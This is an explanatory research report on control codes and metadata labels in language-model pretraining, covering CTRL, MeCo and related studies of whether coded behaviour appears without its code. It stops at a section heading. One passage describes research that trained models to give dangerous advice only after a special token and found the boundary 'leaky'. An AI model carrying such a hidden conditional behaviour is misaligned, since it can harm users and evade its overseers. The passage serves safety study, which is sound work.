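# Control codes and metadata in pretraining: does the coded behaviour appear without the code?

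## Control codes, and how behaviour can appear without them

A control code is a token or short string placed before a piece of training text to indicate its source, style or quality. Codes can be website names, toxicity scores, or invented tokens that mean "good" and "bad". A language model trained on labelled text learns to write differently after each label, so a user can choose a style by typing the label before a request. An early large example is *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), a model of 1.63 billion parameters with codes such as Wikipedia, Horror and Reviews. Developers still use control codes in pretraining, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of general text. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a large model, describes pretraining in which each example opens with a readable string giving its content type, language, domain and source. When the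 label consists of facts about the document, as it does there, the method is called metadata conditioning.

The label is rarely the only sign of where a text came from. A horror story reads like horror with or without the word "Horror" above it. So if someone leaves out the code and types an opening that resembles the labelled text, the model may still show some of the labelled behaviour. How much it shows depends on the prompt and on how the developers used the codes in training, and that amount is hard to interpret without something to compare it with.

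### Prediction with and without a code

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The cat sat on the", the token "mat" gets a high probability and "treaty" a very low one. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in real text. To write new text, the computer draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

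Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a text, each given the tokens before it, yields the probability of the whole text, written p(x):

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂|x₁) × p(x₃|x₁,x₂) × …

Adding a code c changes the mechanics very little. The code sits at the front of the text, every later prediction takes it into account, and the model learns p(x|c), the probability of the text x given the code. But the effect on the output can be large. Keskar and colleagues gave their model the same two words, "A knife", under two codes. Under Horror, the model wrote about a scream and a spider with burning tears in its eyes, and under Reviews it wrote a customer's verdict on a kitchen knife, with a rating of 4.0. A code's *coded domain* is the set of training texts that carried it, so the coded domain of Reviews is a large body of product reviews.

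### Three ways to use codes in training

Keskar and colleagues used the simplest setup, putting a domain code at the start of every training sequence, so their model never trained on text without one.

Another method omits the code from some of the text. When that text is chosen at random, this is called *tag dropout*. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put a "good" or "bad" token before each sentence according to an automatic score, but omitted the token from a random 1% of sentences. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) hid the codes in half of all sequences. Image generators use the same method. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) describes training a single network to generate images both with and without a label by replacing the label with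 a "null" token in part of the training.

The remaining option is to show the codes for most of training and end with a *cooldown*, a last phase on text without codes. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put web addresses before documents for the first 90% of training and used plain documents for the final 10%, so that the model would work for users who supply no address.

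### Four test conditions and a reference model

A test of what happens without the code has to vary two things separately. The code can be present or absent, and the prompt can resemble the coded domain or not. A prompt without a code is an *untagged prompt*, and an untagged prompt whose content is like that of the coded domain is a *resembling prompt*. This gives four conditions:

- code present, prompt like the coded domain: the normal use of a code, where the label and the text agree;
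- code present, prompt unlike the coded domain: a test of how far the code alone can steer;
- code absent, prompt unlike the coded domain: a test of whether the behaviour has spread to prompts that give no reason for it;
- code absent, prompt like the coded domain: a test of whether resemblance can stand in for the code.

The last condition is the easiest to misread. If a model trained with a Horror code continues an untagged opening about footsteps in a dark cellar with horror, its training with the code may not be the reason. A model trained without control codes would also continue with horror, because that is how such scenes go on in ordinary text. The same holds for behaviour that developers would rather avoid. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model it tested was highly likely to give toxic replies to toxic prompts, while harmless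 prompts mostly drew harmless replies. Korbak and colleagues make the same point about programming, where a model prompted with badly written code is likely to add more of it.

We therefore need a *reference model*, trained on the same text with no codes. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles with the web address, country and continent in front, and trained control models on the same articles without these labels. They then asked questions whose answer depends on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and counted how often the model's preference among the answers moved the right way when the country in the prompt changed. At 3 billion parameters, this happened in 24.13% of cases for the label-trained model and 21.36% for the control model on the same prompts, which leaves a difference of 2.77 percentage points for the labelled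 training to explain. These prompts contained the labels, but prompts without labels require the same comparison.

In this report, *leakage* means the appearance of the coded behaviour on untagged prompts, measured against a reference model. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) defines it as the presence of an undesired trait in answers to prompts on the trained topic that don't explicitly ask for the trait. That definition covers only undesired traits and treats the comparison with another model as a separate step. The definition here includes the comparison because a raw rate on prompts that resemble the coded text mixes the effect of the codes with language models' ordinary tendency to continue what they receive.

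The definition also has to cover behaviour that people want. If a code marks toxic text, the developer hopes that toxicity will appear only with the code, and a high untagged rate means that the code has not contained it. If a code marks encyclopaedia articles, the developer would welcome accuracy without the code. A developer can also want both outcomes from one dataset. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained models, with a special token present, on answers that combined dangerous advice with a harmless style, such as writing in German. They wanted the dangerous advice to appear only with the token and the harmless style to appear with or without it. They kept models without the intervention for comparison, and they describe the boundary as "leaky" because prompts similar to the training prompts raised the rate of harmful answers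 even without the token.

### The mixture formula

Probability theory gives a baseline for what to expect when the code is missing. Write x for the prompt, y for the continuation and c for a code. Then

p(y|x) = Σ_c p(y|x,c) × p(c|x)

where Σ_c means "add up over all the codes". In words: take the chance of the continuation under each code, weight it by how probable that code is in view of the prompt, and add the results. Higuchi and colleagues use this decomposition for codes in pretraining, and read it as a sequence of steps in which the model first infers the label from the prompt and then predicts as if that label had been there. The idea is broader than labels. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) applies the same formula to hidden "concepts" that no one ever wrote down, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography, and argues that a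 model picks out the right concept as the prompt supplies more examples of it.

The weight p(c|x) is the *code posterior*, the probability of each code given the text seen so far. Bayes' rule supplies it:

p(c|x) ∝ p(x|c) × p(c)

Here p(c) is the prior, the share of text with code c regardless of the prompt, and ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to 1. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020), which uses a small model with codes to steer a larger one, applies the rule token by token. Each new token multiplies the odds of a code by the token's probability under that code divided by its probability under the alternative. Modest ratios build up fast, so four tokens that are each 2.7 times as likely in one domain as in another multiply the odds of the first domain by about 53.

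To illustrate how this affects behaviour, suppose that 4% of a training set comes from a toxic domain with its own code, and the other 96% carries a different code. Suppose also that 40% of continuations in the toxic domain contain an insult, compared with 1% outside it. For simplicity, assume that both rates are the same for every prompt.

Start with an untagged prompt that is equally likely in both domains and so gives no hint. The posterior equals the prior, and the expected rate of insults is

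0.04 × 0.40 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0256, or about 2.6%.

Now take a prompt that is 50 times likelier in the toxic domain than outside it. The toxic domain gets the weight 0.04 × 50 = 2, and the rest of the text gets 0.96 × 1 = 0.96. The posterior of the toxic code is therefore 2 / 2.96, or about 68%, and the expected rate is

0.68 × 0.40 + 0.32 × 0.01 ≈ 0.27, or about 27%.

That is a tenfold rise with no code anywhere in the prompt. The four conditions then look like this for a perfectly fitted model:

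| | Prompt resembles the toxic domain | Prompt gives no hint |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic code present | 40% | 40% |
| No code | about 27% | about 2.6% |

The 27% is the share of continuations that are rude, not a mild rudeness present in all of them. The posterior also depends on the tokens the model has already written, so an opening insult raises it further, and the rest of the continuation tends to be rude too.

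The prior should be each source's real share of the training data, because a model that fits its training text has to reflect those shares. Keskar and colleagues used Bayes' rule for another purpose, to rank the sources that a given sentence might have come from. They gave every source the same prior because they found that the real shares favoured the big sources too heavily. That is sensible for ranking, but it would mislead here, where equal priors would give the toxic code in the example a posterior of 98% and put the expected rate at 39%.

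### When the formula binds

The formula is true of the training text. It also describes a particular model only if that model's training included text without codes and the model fitted that text well.

Random tag dropout is the simplest case. *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) shows that an image model's predictions without the label match the unlabelled data as a whole, provided that labels are dropped independently of content, the network has enough capacity and training succeeds. The same reasoning applies to text. Because a reference model is trained on that same unlabelled data, an ideal one would also produce insults after 27% of resembling prompts in the example above. The behaviour appears without its code at a high rate, but the leakage is zero because the codes have not changed that rate. A gap between the two models, in either direction, needs another explanation, such as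 imperfect fitting or labelling that depends on content.

Higuchi and colleagues offer some evidence that real training can come close to the ideal. They used artificial grammars, so they knew exactly which hidden rules had produced each sequence, and compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. At the fiftieth token of sequences without codes, the reference model had a loss of 0.7483, and the models trained with codes had losses between 0.7479 and 0.7484. But average loss is a coarse measure, and they also found in the same experiments that training with codes can make a model worse at inferring the code from a very short prompt.

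The result is different when the content affects whether the code is dropped, because a missing label is then evidence about the content. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) used a corpus in which 4.14% of samples were toxic, close to the 4% in the invented example. They labelled 90% of the toxic samples but left between 65% and 79% of all samples unlabelled, depending on the type of label. Toxic samples therefore made up only about 0.5% to 0.6% of the unlabelled text. A model that fits such data well should treat an unlabelled prompt as probably harmless from the outset.

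The invented example shows how strong this effect could be. If the toxic domain keeps its 4% share, 90% of it carries the code, and everything else is unlabelled, toxic passages make up about 0.4% of the untagged text. The same prompt is still 50 times more likely in the toxic domain, but it now raises the posterior to only 17%, and the expected rate of insults falls from the reference model's 27% to about 8%. The formula still holds, with the prior of the untagged text in place of the prior of the whole corpus. The drop looks like successful confinement, but it results only from the model learning which texts tend to lack a label.

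If the code was on every sequence, the formula gives no guarantee. One could still compute the mixture from outside by running the model once under each code and averaging the predictions with the right weights. But nothing in training pushed the model to do that averaging itself when the code is absent, and it never saw untagged text. Gao and colleagues found that a model trained only on documents with web addresses averaged 50.3 on ten standard tasks when tested without addresses, compared with 55.7 for a model with ordinary training. This shows a loss of ability, but not which domain's behaviour such a model falls back on. It could be that of the most common domain, that of the domain the prompt resembles, or something less orderly.

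Some cases fall in between. Korbak and colleagues left the token off 1% of sentences because, they say, text without tokens is probably "out-of-distribution" for the model, meaning unlike anything in its training. They found that this slightly improved a measure of general ability. But they chose the sentences at random, so a long document with no tokens would almost never have occurred in their data. Their model had some practice with single sentences without tokens, but much less with whole documents without them. A cooldown gives far more of this practice because none of its documents have tokens. How closely the formula describes the model after a cooldown depends on how thoroughly the cooldown has refitted the model.

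### A missing code and a contrary code

Omitting a code is different from using its opposite. Krause and colleagues pair each control code with an "anti control code" for the unwanted attribute, and the good and bad tokens of Korbak and colleagues form a similar pair. In the invented example, the code for harmless text fixes the domain, so the expected rate of insults is 1% even after the resembling prompt. With no code, the expected rate after that prompt is 27%. A low rate under a "good" token is therefore compatible with a much higher rate under no token. This matters for the published results because Korbak and colleagues put the good token first when they sampled from their label-trained models.

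Gao and colleagues compared prompts with and without a web address on one model, which had gone through a cooldown. On a test of everyday knowledge, the model answered 54.7% of questions correctly with no address in the prompt. It scored 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with the address of a trivia site. The difference between no address and 4chan is small enough to be noise on a sample of 1,000 questions. The trivia address clearly improved the score, so on this task the model did not behave by default as if that address were present.

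## CTRL: a domain code on every training sequence

When CTRL appeared in 2019, it was the largest publicly released language model, according to its developers. It is small by current standards, but it remains the clearest case of a model trained with a code on every sequence.

### How Keskar and colleagues built it

Keskar and colleagues collected 180 GB of text, which filtering and compressed storage reduced to 140 GB. The text included Wikipedia in four languages, old books from Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews, news, translated parliamentary records, posts from 45 Reddit forums, and OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages linked from Reddit. Each source had its own domain code, about fifty in all. The code was Books for Project Gutenberg, Links for OpenWebText, Horror for the horror story forum, and Legal for the legal advice forum.

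CTRL was trained on one long stream of tokens, cut into sequences of 256 tokens for one version of the model and 512 for another. Every sequence began with its domain code. A novel of 100,000 tokens would become several hundred sequences in the 256-token version, each starting with the code Books, even where the cut fell in the middle of a sentence.

The secondary codes were star ratings for reviews, the markers "Title:" and "Text:" for Reddit posts, and web addresses for web pages. Keskar and colleagues put the domain code first in every sequence, but inserted secondary codes where they belonged in the text, often at the start of a document. A sequence that began halfway through a review would therefore open with the domain code Reviews but have no rating for that review. So the model was trained to continue some reviews without seeing their ratings, but never to continue text without a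 domain code.

The knife review looks just like such a sequence. The prompt contained no rating, so after a short verdict the model wrote "Rating: 4.0" and began a second, favourable review under that heading.

### One prompt, several codes

The knife sample comes from a set where Keskar and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed the code. Under Relationships, "My neighbor is" produced a complaint that the neighbour is a jerk, followed by a story about an apartment complex where everyone used to get along. Under Legal, it produced text about a neighbour threatening to sue over the use of a pool, and then about a lease agreement. The prompt "Anarchism" produced an encyclopaedia entry under Wikipedia and, under Books, a plea for anarchism in the style of an old pamphlet, with the line breaks of a printed page.

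The codes also worked without a prompt. The Reviews code with a rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, and with a rating of 1.0 it produced complaints about a flimsy phone case.

All of these prompts are very short, and people write about knives and neighbours in many domains. Such a prompt barely changes the posterior over codes, so it provides almost no evidence that conflicts with the given code. The samples show that a code can determine the style when the content leaves it open, but they can't show whether the code or the content has more influence when the content strongly suggests a different style.

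They are also chosen examples, one text per combination, and the paper doesn't count how often a code had the intended effect. Such a count would have been a poor measure of the shares of continuations in the mixture formula, because Keskar and colleagues recommend a nearly greedy sampling method, which almost always takes the most probable next token and penalizes tokens that have already appeared. If a model gave horror 30% of the probability and reviews 70%, this method could produce a review every time.

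### Invented addresses and mixed codes

Web addresses allow finer control, and the user can make them up. Keskar and colleagues wrote a CNN address ending in "us-president-meets-british-pm" and changed only the year. With 2007 in the address, the model wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair, with 2014 about Barack Obama and David Cameron, and with 2018 about Donald Trump and Theresa May. Blair had left office three months before the date in the first address, so the model matched leaders to dates only approximately. They also put "star-spotted" in the addresses of two sites. The CNN address produced text about an astronomical discovery, and the entertainment site's address produced text about a sighting of Winona Ryder.

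Code and content are hard to separate in these examples. The address is a code because of its position, but it includes words such as "president" and "star" that would suggest a subject anywhere in a text. The samples also show that the site and the date change how the model interprets those words.

The samples that mix codes bear more directly on whether coded behaviour appears without its code. In one, Keskar and colleagues combined Diet, the code of a forum about low-carbohydrate eating, with a prompt in the format of the translation data: "English:", a sentence about losing ten kilograms, then "German:". The model translated the sentence and went on alternating between English and German lines, mostly keeping to the theme. It had learned this behaviour under the domain code Translation, which was not in the input, and apparently produced it under Diet because the prompt had the right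 format.

The lines also followed on from one another, unlike those generated with the Translation code. The CTRL paper attributes this difference to the training data, since the translation data consisted of shuffled single lines and the Diet data had longer connected passages. If so, the Diet code made the lines coherent, while the prompt determined their format.

In the other mixed sample, the code was Politics, for an American politics forum, and the prompt was a title in French. The model wrote a French post in that forum's layout, although Keskar and colleagues had found no such combination in the training data. Both samples suggest that content can bring out a skill without its usual domain code. But each is a single text, and the first still contained the language markers, which Keskar and colleagues also count as control codes. They also had no reference model for comparison, and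 such a model might well have continued the regular English and German pattern too.

### Ranking the likely sources of a text

Keskar and colleagues rank a text's likely sources using Bayes' rule with equal priors, which they call source attribution. For "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent," the top three sources were the forums for legal advice, personal finance and frugal living. Forums on fitness, weight loss and the keto diet ranked highest for a sentence warning against carbohydrates. For the opening of a Shakespeare sonnet, Project Gutenberg ranked first and Wikipedia second.

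The method's rankings can change with punctuation. For "Global warming is a lie" with a full stop, the top two sources were an unpopular-opinions forum and a conspiracy forum. Without the full stop, a forum that explains things in simple terms ranked first, and the conspiracy forum dropped out of the top three. The CTRL paper notes this sensitivity. It also warns that attribution does not measure truth, since opposite claims often have the same likely sources. For example, the science forum is in the top three both for global warming as a lie and for global warming as a real phenomenon. The published table gives rankings without probabilities, and the paper doesn't report how often the method finds the right source for texts of known origin.

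Even so, the sensible rankings are good evidence that a text's content carries information about its code. If the model's predictions for the landlord sentence were the same under every code, the model could not rank the codes. The differences are also large enough to pick out small forums from a list of about fifty sources.

A program outside the model identifies the landlord sentence as legal advice by comparing the results of about fifty separate calculations, one for each code. This doesn't show that the model will recognise the sentence as legal advice when someone types it without a code. Training did little to teach the model to make the comparison internally, because the first token always gave the domain, and guessing the domain from the text could not have improved the next prediction.

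This argument is limited because the Links code covered web pages of every kind, so within that domain the model had to use the text itself to tell a match report from a recipe. It could well do the same for prompts with no code. The attribution results are equally compatible with the model doing this and not doing it.

### Later tests of code against content

Other researchers soon used CTRL as a baseline and measured rates that the original paper does not report. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) compared it with a technique that steers an ordinary model through a small add-on classifier. They always gave CTRL a matching code, and left it out for two of their seven topics, military and space, because it had no code for them. The prompts were bland openings such as "In summary", and they generated only one text per prompt because the sampling was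 near-greedy.

Human raters judged half of CTRL's 100 texts to be on topic, ranging from all 20 texts for religion (under the code Christianity) to a quarter of those for legal subjects. For sentiment, with prompts such as "The chicken" and a review code with a high or low rating, raters found the intended tone in 76.7% of 30 texts. In these small samples, even a matching code on a simple prompt had a rather uneven effect.

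The code's influence shrank when the prompt pulled the other way. *DExperts* (2021) describes a test on 10,000 openings from web text, sorted by how GPT-2, a model without control codes, had continued them. Neutral openings had led to positive and negative continuations about equally often. The other two groups had led almost always to one or the other. CTRL continued them with Reviews and a rating of 5.0 or 1.0, and a classifier counted the positive continuations:

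| Share of positive continuations | Negative openings | Neutral openings | Positive openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL, rating 5.0 | 18.9% | 61.8% | not tested |
| CTRL, rating 1.0 | not tested | 37.6% | 79.1% |
| GPT-2, no code | 0% | 50.0% | 99.1% |

On neutral openings, raising the rating from worst to best increased the share of positive texts by 24 percentage points. With the rating held at 5.0, switching from neutral to negative openings lowered it by 43 points. A five-star code on a negative opening gave far fewer positive texts than a one-star code on a positive opening. The comparison with GPT-2 is less informative than it looks, because the researchers selected the openings by GPT-2's behaviour, and another model would probably score further from 0% and 100% even with no code. *DExperts* concludes that CTRL behaves like a standard language model on prompts outside the review domain,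 with good fluency and poor control.

Krause and colleagues found much the same with the openings of book chapters, each at least 150 characters long. On a five-point scale of positivity, raters gave CTRL's texts 2.86 with the positive review code and 2.90 with the negative one, so the choice of code had no visible effect on tone. The domain code had some effect on form. Raters thought 29% to 32% of the texts resembled Amazon reviews, against 8% for a version of GPT-2. In one published pair, CTRL wrote the same six sentences about a woman with messy hair and red eyes under both codes before the texts diverged. Krause and colleagues also tried "Books Rating:", a combination of codes that CTRL had not seen in training, and noticed no change in sentiment.

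*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) compares CTRL's output under two codes, Links and Wikipedia, using an automatic toxicity scorer. With no prompt, the Wikipedia code produced clearly milder text. The study then prompted the model with about 100,000 half-sentences from web pages, averaging about twelve tokens each. After harmless prompts, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts was 50% under Links and 44% under Wikipedia. After toxic prompts, it was 85% and 82%. Differences in this measure shrink as it nears 100%, but the averages of the worst toxicity scores were also close.

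The result surprised Gehman and colleagues. CTRL with the Wikipedia code was the same model that had learned from web pages as well, although they describe it as trained on Wikipedia alone. A dozen tokens of web text were apparently enough to bring out much of what it had learned from those pages, despite the Wikipedia code.

The code sometimes changed CTRL's output even when the prompt resembled text from another domain. *BOLD* (2021), a study of social bias in generated text, gave CTRL openings from Wikipedia articles under three codes. For 3,009 openings about professions in the arts and entertainment, a word-based measure classed 15.9% of the texts as male or female under Wikipedia, 11.4% under Opinion, and 7.7% under Thoughts, the code for a forum of passing observations. The forum codes thus lowered the rate, by about half under Thoughts. Some of the drop may come from differences in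 length or subject, since a text that never mentions a person is unlikely to be classed as male or female.

### What happens with no code

These experiments paired the code with prompts that agreed with it, neutral prompts, and prompts that conflicted with it. None removed the code, so they don't show what CTRL does with an untagged prompt.

When a prompt has no code, its first word takes the position that always held a code during training. The word might act as an unfamiliar code, or the model might rely on the rest of the prompt. The training objective doesn't favour either outcome.

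The nearest thing to a test comes from putting unfamiliar words in that first position. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) mentions, without figures, that codes outside CTRL's own set lead to "very bad generations". Krause and colleagues published three examples in which History, Space or Education replaced the code and was followed by "Title: In a shocking finding". All three continuations had features of Reddit posts, with more titles, comments, scores or apologies for formatting. The History text soon broke down into repeated letters, and the Education text shifted to a post by an atheist with religious grandparents.

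"Title:" was a secondary code for Reddit posts, so it is a plausible source of that layout. If so, a cue in the prompt partly replaced the missing domain code, and the unfamiliar word had little effect. Three texts are too few to establish this, and they still contained a secondary code.

Running CTRL without a code would not have been enough to measure leakage, because that also requires a comparison model trained on the same 140 GB without codes, and Keskar and colleagues did not release one. GPT-2, the usual comparison, had different training data, so a difference between the two models could come from either the text or the codes.

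## Web addresses shown in training and then withdrawn

CTRL's training did not specify what should happen when the code is missing. Gao and colleagues' method, MeCo ("metadata conditioning then cooldown"), handles that case through its cooldown.

"Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training" starts from the observation that ordinary pretraining doesn't show the model where a text comes from. A meme joking that "Tim doesn't cook anymore" and a biography of Apple's Tim Cook both appear as plain text, without the web addresses that would distinguish them.

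### How MeCo works

For the first 90% of training, each document follows a short header made up of the label "URL:", the site's domain name and a blank line. The domain name is the control code, so every English Wikipedia article gets the same code, en.wikipedia.org, whatever its subject. There are far more codes than CTRL's fifty or so, and each is rare. The most common, en.wikipedia.org, covers 0.256% of documents in the main corpus.

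The loss covers only the document tokens, so the model can use the address to predict the text but isn't trained to predict the address itself. Gao and colleagues tried including the header in the loss and found that this slightly lowered scores. *Step 3.5 Flash* included it at first and dropped it later, on the hypothesis that the model had by then learned to use the labels. The choice affects how the model learns the prior p(c) in the mixture formula. A model that has to predict the code at the start of each document learns the prior directly, while in MeCo the model can learn how much weight each source deserves only from the untagged text.

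Each training sequence of 8,192 tokens contains several documents and starts at the beginning of one. The model cannot attend from one document to another, so it cannot use one document's address when predicting the text of the next.

The last 10% of training is the cooldown, when the headers are removed and nothing else changes. The learning rate keeps falling on the same schedule, and the documents are new ones from the same corpus.

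In the main experiment, the MeCo model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens from DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages, with addresses on the first 144 billion tokens and none on the last 16 billion. The reference model was the same size and trained on the same amount of text without addresses. Gao and colleagues tested both on ten standard benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, with five worked examples and no address in each prompt. MeCo averaged 56.7 and the reference model 55.7. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo matched it with a third less data.

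### Four training mixtures, tested without an address

To test whether the cooldown was necessary, they also trained one model with addresses on every document and another with the same 10% of untagged text scattered throughout training, which amounts to tag dropout. None of the four models had an address in the prompt at test time.

| Training text | Average of ten tests | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
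|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addresses | 55.7 | 64.8 | 42.7 | 35.2 |
| Addresses always | 50.3 | 37.2 | 28.8 | 41.0 |
| 90% with, 10% without, mixed | 56.4 | 63.7 | 43.1 | 39.9 |
| MeCo | 56.7 | 63.8 | 44.1 | 38.5 |

The model with addresses on every document lost 5.4 points on average. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, account for about three quarters of the total loss. Scores on seven other tests fell by between 1.4 and 5.2 points. The score on ARC-Easy, which has easier science questions, fell by only 2.7 points, so the 13.9-point drop on ARC-Challenge is hard to explain, and the MeCo paper offers no explanation. Each figure comes from a single training run.

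The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, even went up, but that may not be an improvement. The reference model's score on this test fell from 39.1 after 16 billion tokens to 35.2 at the end, while its scores on most of the other tests rose. A high score can just mean that a model has learned less of what people write on the web.

A model that has never seen untagged text gets worse when the address is missing, but it doesn't collapse. If the model had averaged its predictions over all addresses in the right proportions, as in the mixture formula, it should have scored about as well as the reference model. It scored clearly lower, so it was probably not doing that averaging, at least on the two tests that fell most. We don't know what it did instead. Gao and colleagues give no score for this model with an address in the prompt, so we can't separate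 the effect of the missing address from any general weakness.

The recovery to 56.7 after a cooldown is more informative. The reference model averaged only 48.7 after its first 16 billion tokens, so that much untagged text is far from enough to teach a model what it needs for 56.7. MeCo must have learned most of its ability from documents with addresses, and it can use that ability without them. This is a broad and desirable form of coded behaviour without the code. But general knowledge and reading skill are common to thousands of coded domains, so their transfer to untagged prompts doesn't imply that the peculiar habits of one site transfer too.

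The timing of the untagged text seems to matter much less than its presence. Mixing it in scored 56.4 and saving it for the end scored 56.7. To estimate the noise, Gao and colleagues repeated the last tenth of standard training on three different sets of documents, which averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. The 0.3 gap is larger than that 0.2 spread, but the repeats don't capture variation from the first 90% of training. A cooldown of 20% scored 56.8 and one of 30% scored 56.2.

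### Steering after the cooldown

Sixteen billion tokens without addresses did not make the addresses useless. Gao and colleagues put three kinds of prompt to the finished MeCo model, this time without worked examples, so that the address would have more influence:

| Address in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
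| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

Across the four tests, the trivia site's address raised scores by about 3.5 points and 4chan's lowered them by about 1.7. The untagged scores are closer to the 4chan scores, probably because the trivia site's address leads the model to predict correct answers to quiz questions more than 4chan's address or an empty header does. This doesn't mean that the untagged model tends to write like 4chan users, since the tests measure correct answers to multiple-choice questions, not offensiveness.

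The addresses need not exist. As Keskar and colleagues had done with CTRL, Gao and colleagues invented some. They made up one for each kind of test, such as www.factquizmaster.com for a science test, and did not try several to find the best. With these addresses in the prompt and the five worked examples restored, MeCo's average rose from 56.7 to 57.2. The reference model's average barely changed, from 55.7 to 55.8.

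The toxicity test used 4,096 short texts from each model, scored by Detoxify, an automatic classifier of toxic comments. The models generated the texts either with no prompt or from the address en.wikipedia.org. The address lowered the average toxicity of both models, and it lowered MeCo's more. The reference model never had an address as a code, but web pages mention addresses in their ordinary text, and a standard model can learn from these mentions what sort of writing belongs with Wikipedia. Some of the reduction in MeCo would therefore have happened without codes in training, and only the extra reduction is an effect of MeCo.

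An empty prompt is also the easiest case for a code, because no text conflicts with it. CTRL's Wikipedia code made little difference when the prompt was a toxic half-sentence. Gao and colleagues did not test MeCo on such prompts, with or without the address.

### Random strings in place of addresses

A domain name can help a model by showing which documents belong together and through the meaning of its words. To separate these two effects, Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with its own random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", and trained the model again. It averaged 56.7, the same as with the real domain names.

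The benefit on untagged benchmarks therefore comes from the grouping. A random string doesn't suggest an encyclopaedia or a forum, so the model can only learn what the string stands for from the documents that carry it. This is consistent with the mixture formula, in which the code posterior depends on how the text differs between groups, not on the groups' names.

A code's meaning matters again when someone wants to use it to steer the model. The address www.factquizmaster.com may work because "fact" and "quiz" appear elsewhere in the training data, but a newly invented random string probably wouldn't. The published score for random strings comes from prompts without any code, so the experiment doesn't measure how well those strings steer the model.

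Other kinds of label did about as well. Full addresses scored 56.8. Short topics written by another language model, such as "technology leader biography", scored 56.6, though producing them took about as much computing as training the model. Reducing the address to its ending, such as "org", scored 56.2. Keeping only the most common 0.2% of domain names and marking all others as "unknown" scored 56.4. Gao and colleagues conclude from the last two results that labels should sort sites into fairly fine groups and that rare sites also contribute. The scores fit that conclusion, but they come from single runs and differ by only a few tenths of a point, and every variant still beat the reference model.

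The paper offers two tentative explanations. The labels may let the model identify which sources are worth learning from, or they may only help it organise what it learns, without distinguishing sources by quality.

### Two attempts to find out which labels help

The benefit doesn't appear in every setup. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. Each sequence began with two special tokens enclosing a space for the label. The space held a label in 90% of cases and was empty in the other 10%, which were spread evenly through training. The researchers also left it empty at test time. The empty space therefore marked a "no label" condition that the models had been trained on and could detect, like the null token of an image generator.

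With five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained on full web addresses averaged 47.8 on nine tests, compared with 46.7 for standard training. Without worked examples, the two scored almost the same, at 46.9 and 46.7, which agrees with what Higuchi and colleagues found about short prompts. Coarse labels for quality or topic did not improve scores. MeCo also brought no gain, scoring 46.2 without examples and 46.7 with them. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* mentions differences in data, models and testing software as possible reasons.

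The same experiments include a way to make a label's influence stronger than usual. Before a language model assigns probabilities, it computes a raw score for every possible next token. The method combines the scores that the model gives with and without the label:

adjusted score = unlabelled score + γ × (labelled score − unlabelled score)

With γ = 0 the label has no effect, with γ = 1 it has its normal effect, and a larger γ exaggerates whatever difference the label makes. In one test, the prompt was "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" and the label named a personal blog about fashion and beauty. At γ = 0 the model wrote that Caesar was trying to become king. At γ = 1 it began with the assassins' fear for their power and then moved on to Roman clothing. At γ = 2 it gave the reason as "his taste in makeup".

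If the fashion-blog behaviour had leaked fully into predictions made without the label, the bracket in the formula would be close to zero and changing γ would have little effect. The labelled and unlabelled predictions clearly differ on this prompt, but there is only one sample for each setting, and a sentence about Caesar doesn't resemble a fashion blog.

In the follow-up study, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) tested finer labels in the same setup, including the 10% of empty labels. Replacing three coarse quality grades with a two-digit score raised the average from 46.6 to 47.3. Replacing 576 fixed combinations of topic and format with free-form descriptions by a language model raised it from 46.7 to 47.3. Full web addresses reached 47.7 in this round, which averaged three runs. So quality and topic labels can help after all, if they are detailed enough.

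They also tested the parts of the addresses separately. The domain name alone scored 47.2 and the part after it 46.9. The opening "https://" scored 46.6, even though it received most of the model's attention, which is the weight the model gives to earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. In MeCo, by contrast, full addresses were hardly better than domain names.

*Beyond URLs* also tested five new tokens that were the same for every document and so contained no information about it. The model trained with them averaged 47.1, a gain of 0.4 points. An empty pair of opening and closing tokens had brought no gain, so the five tokens did have some effect, and the attention the five tokens received differed between good and poor documents. But because uninformative labels can bring a gain, a better average without labels doesn't prove that a model has learned anything from the content of its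 labels.

### Labels at the end, and probes inside the model

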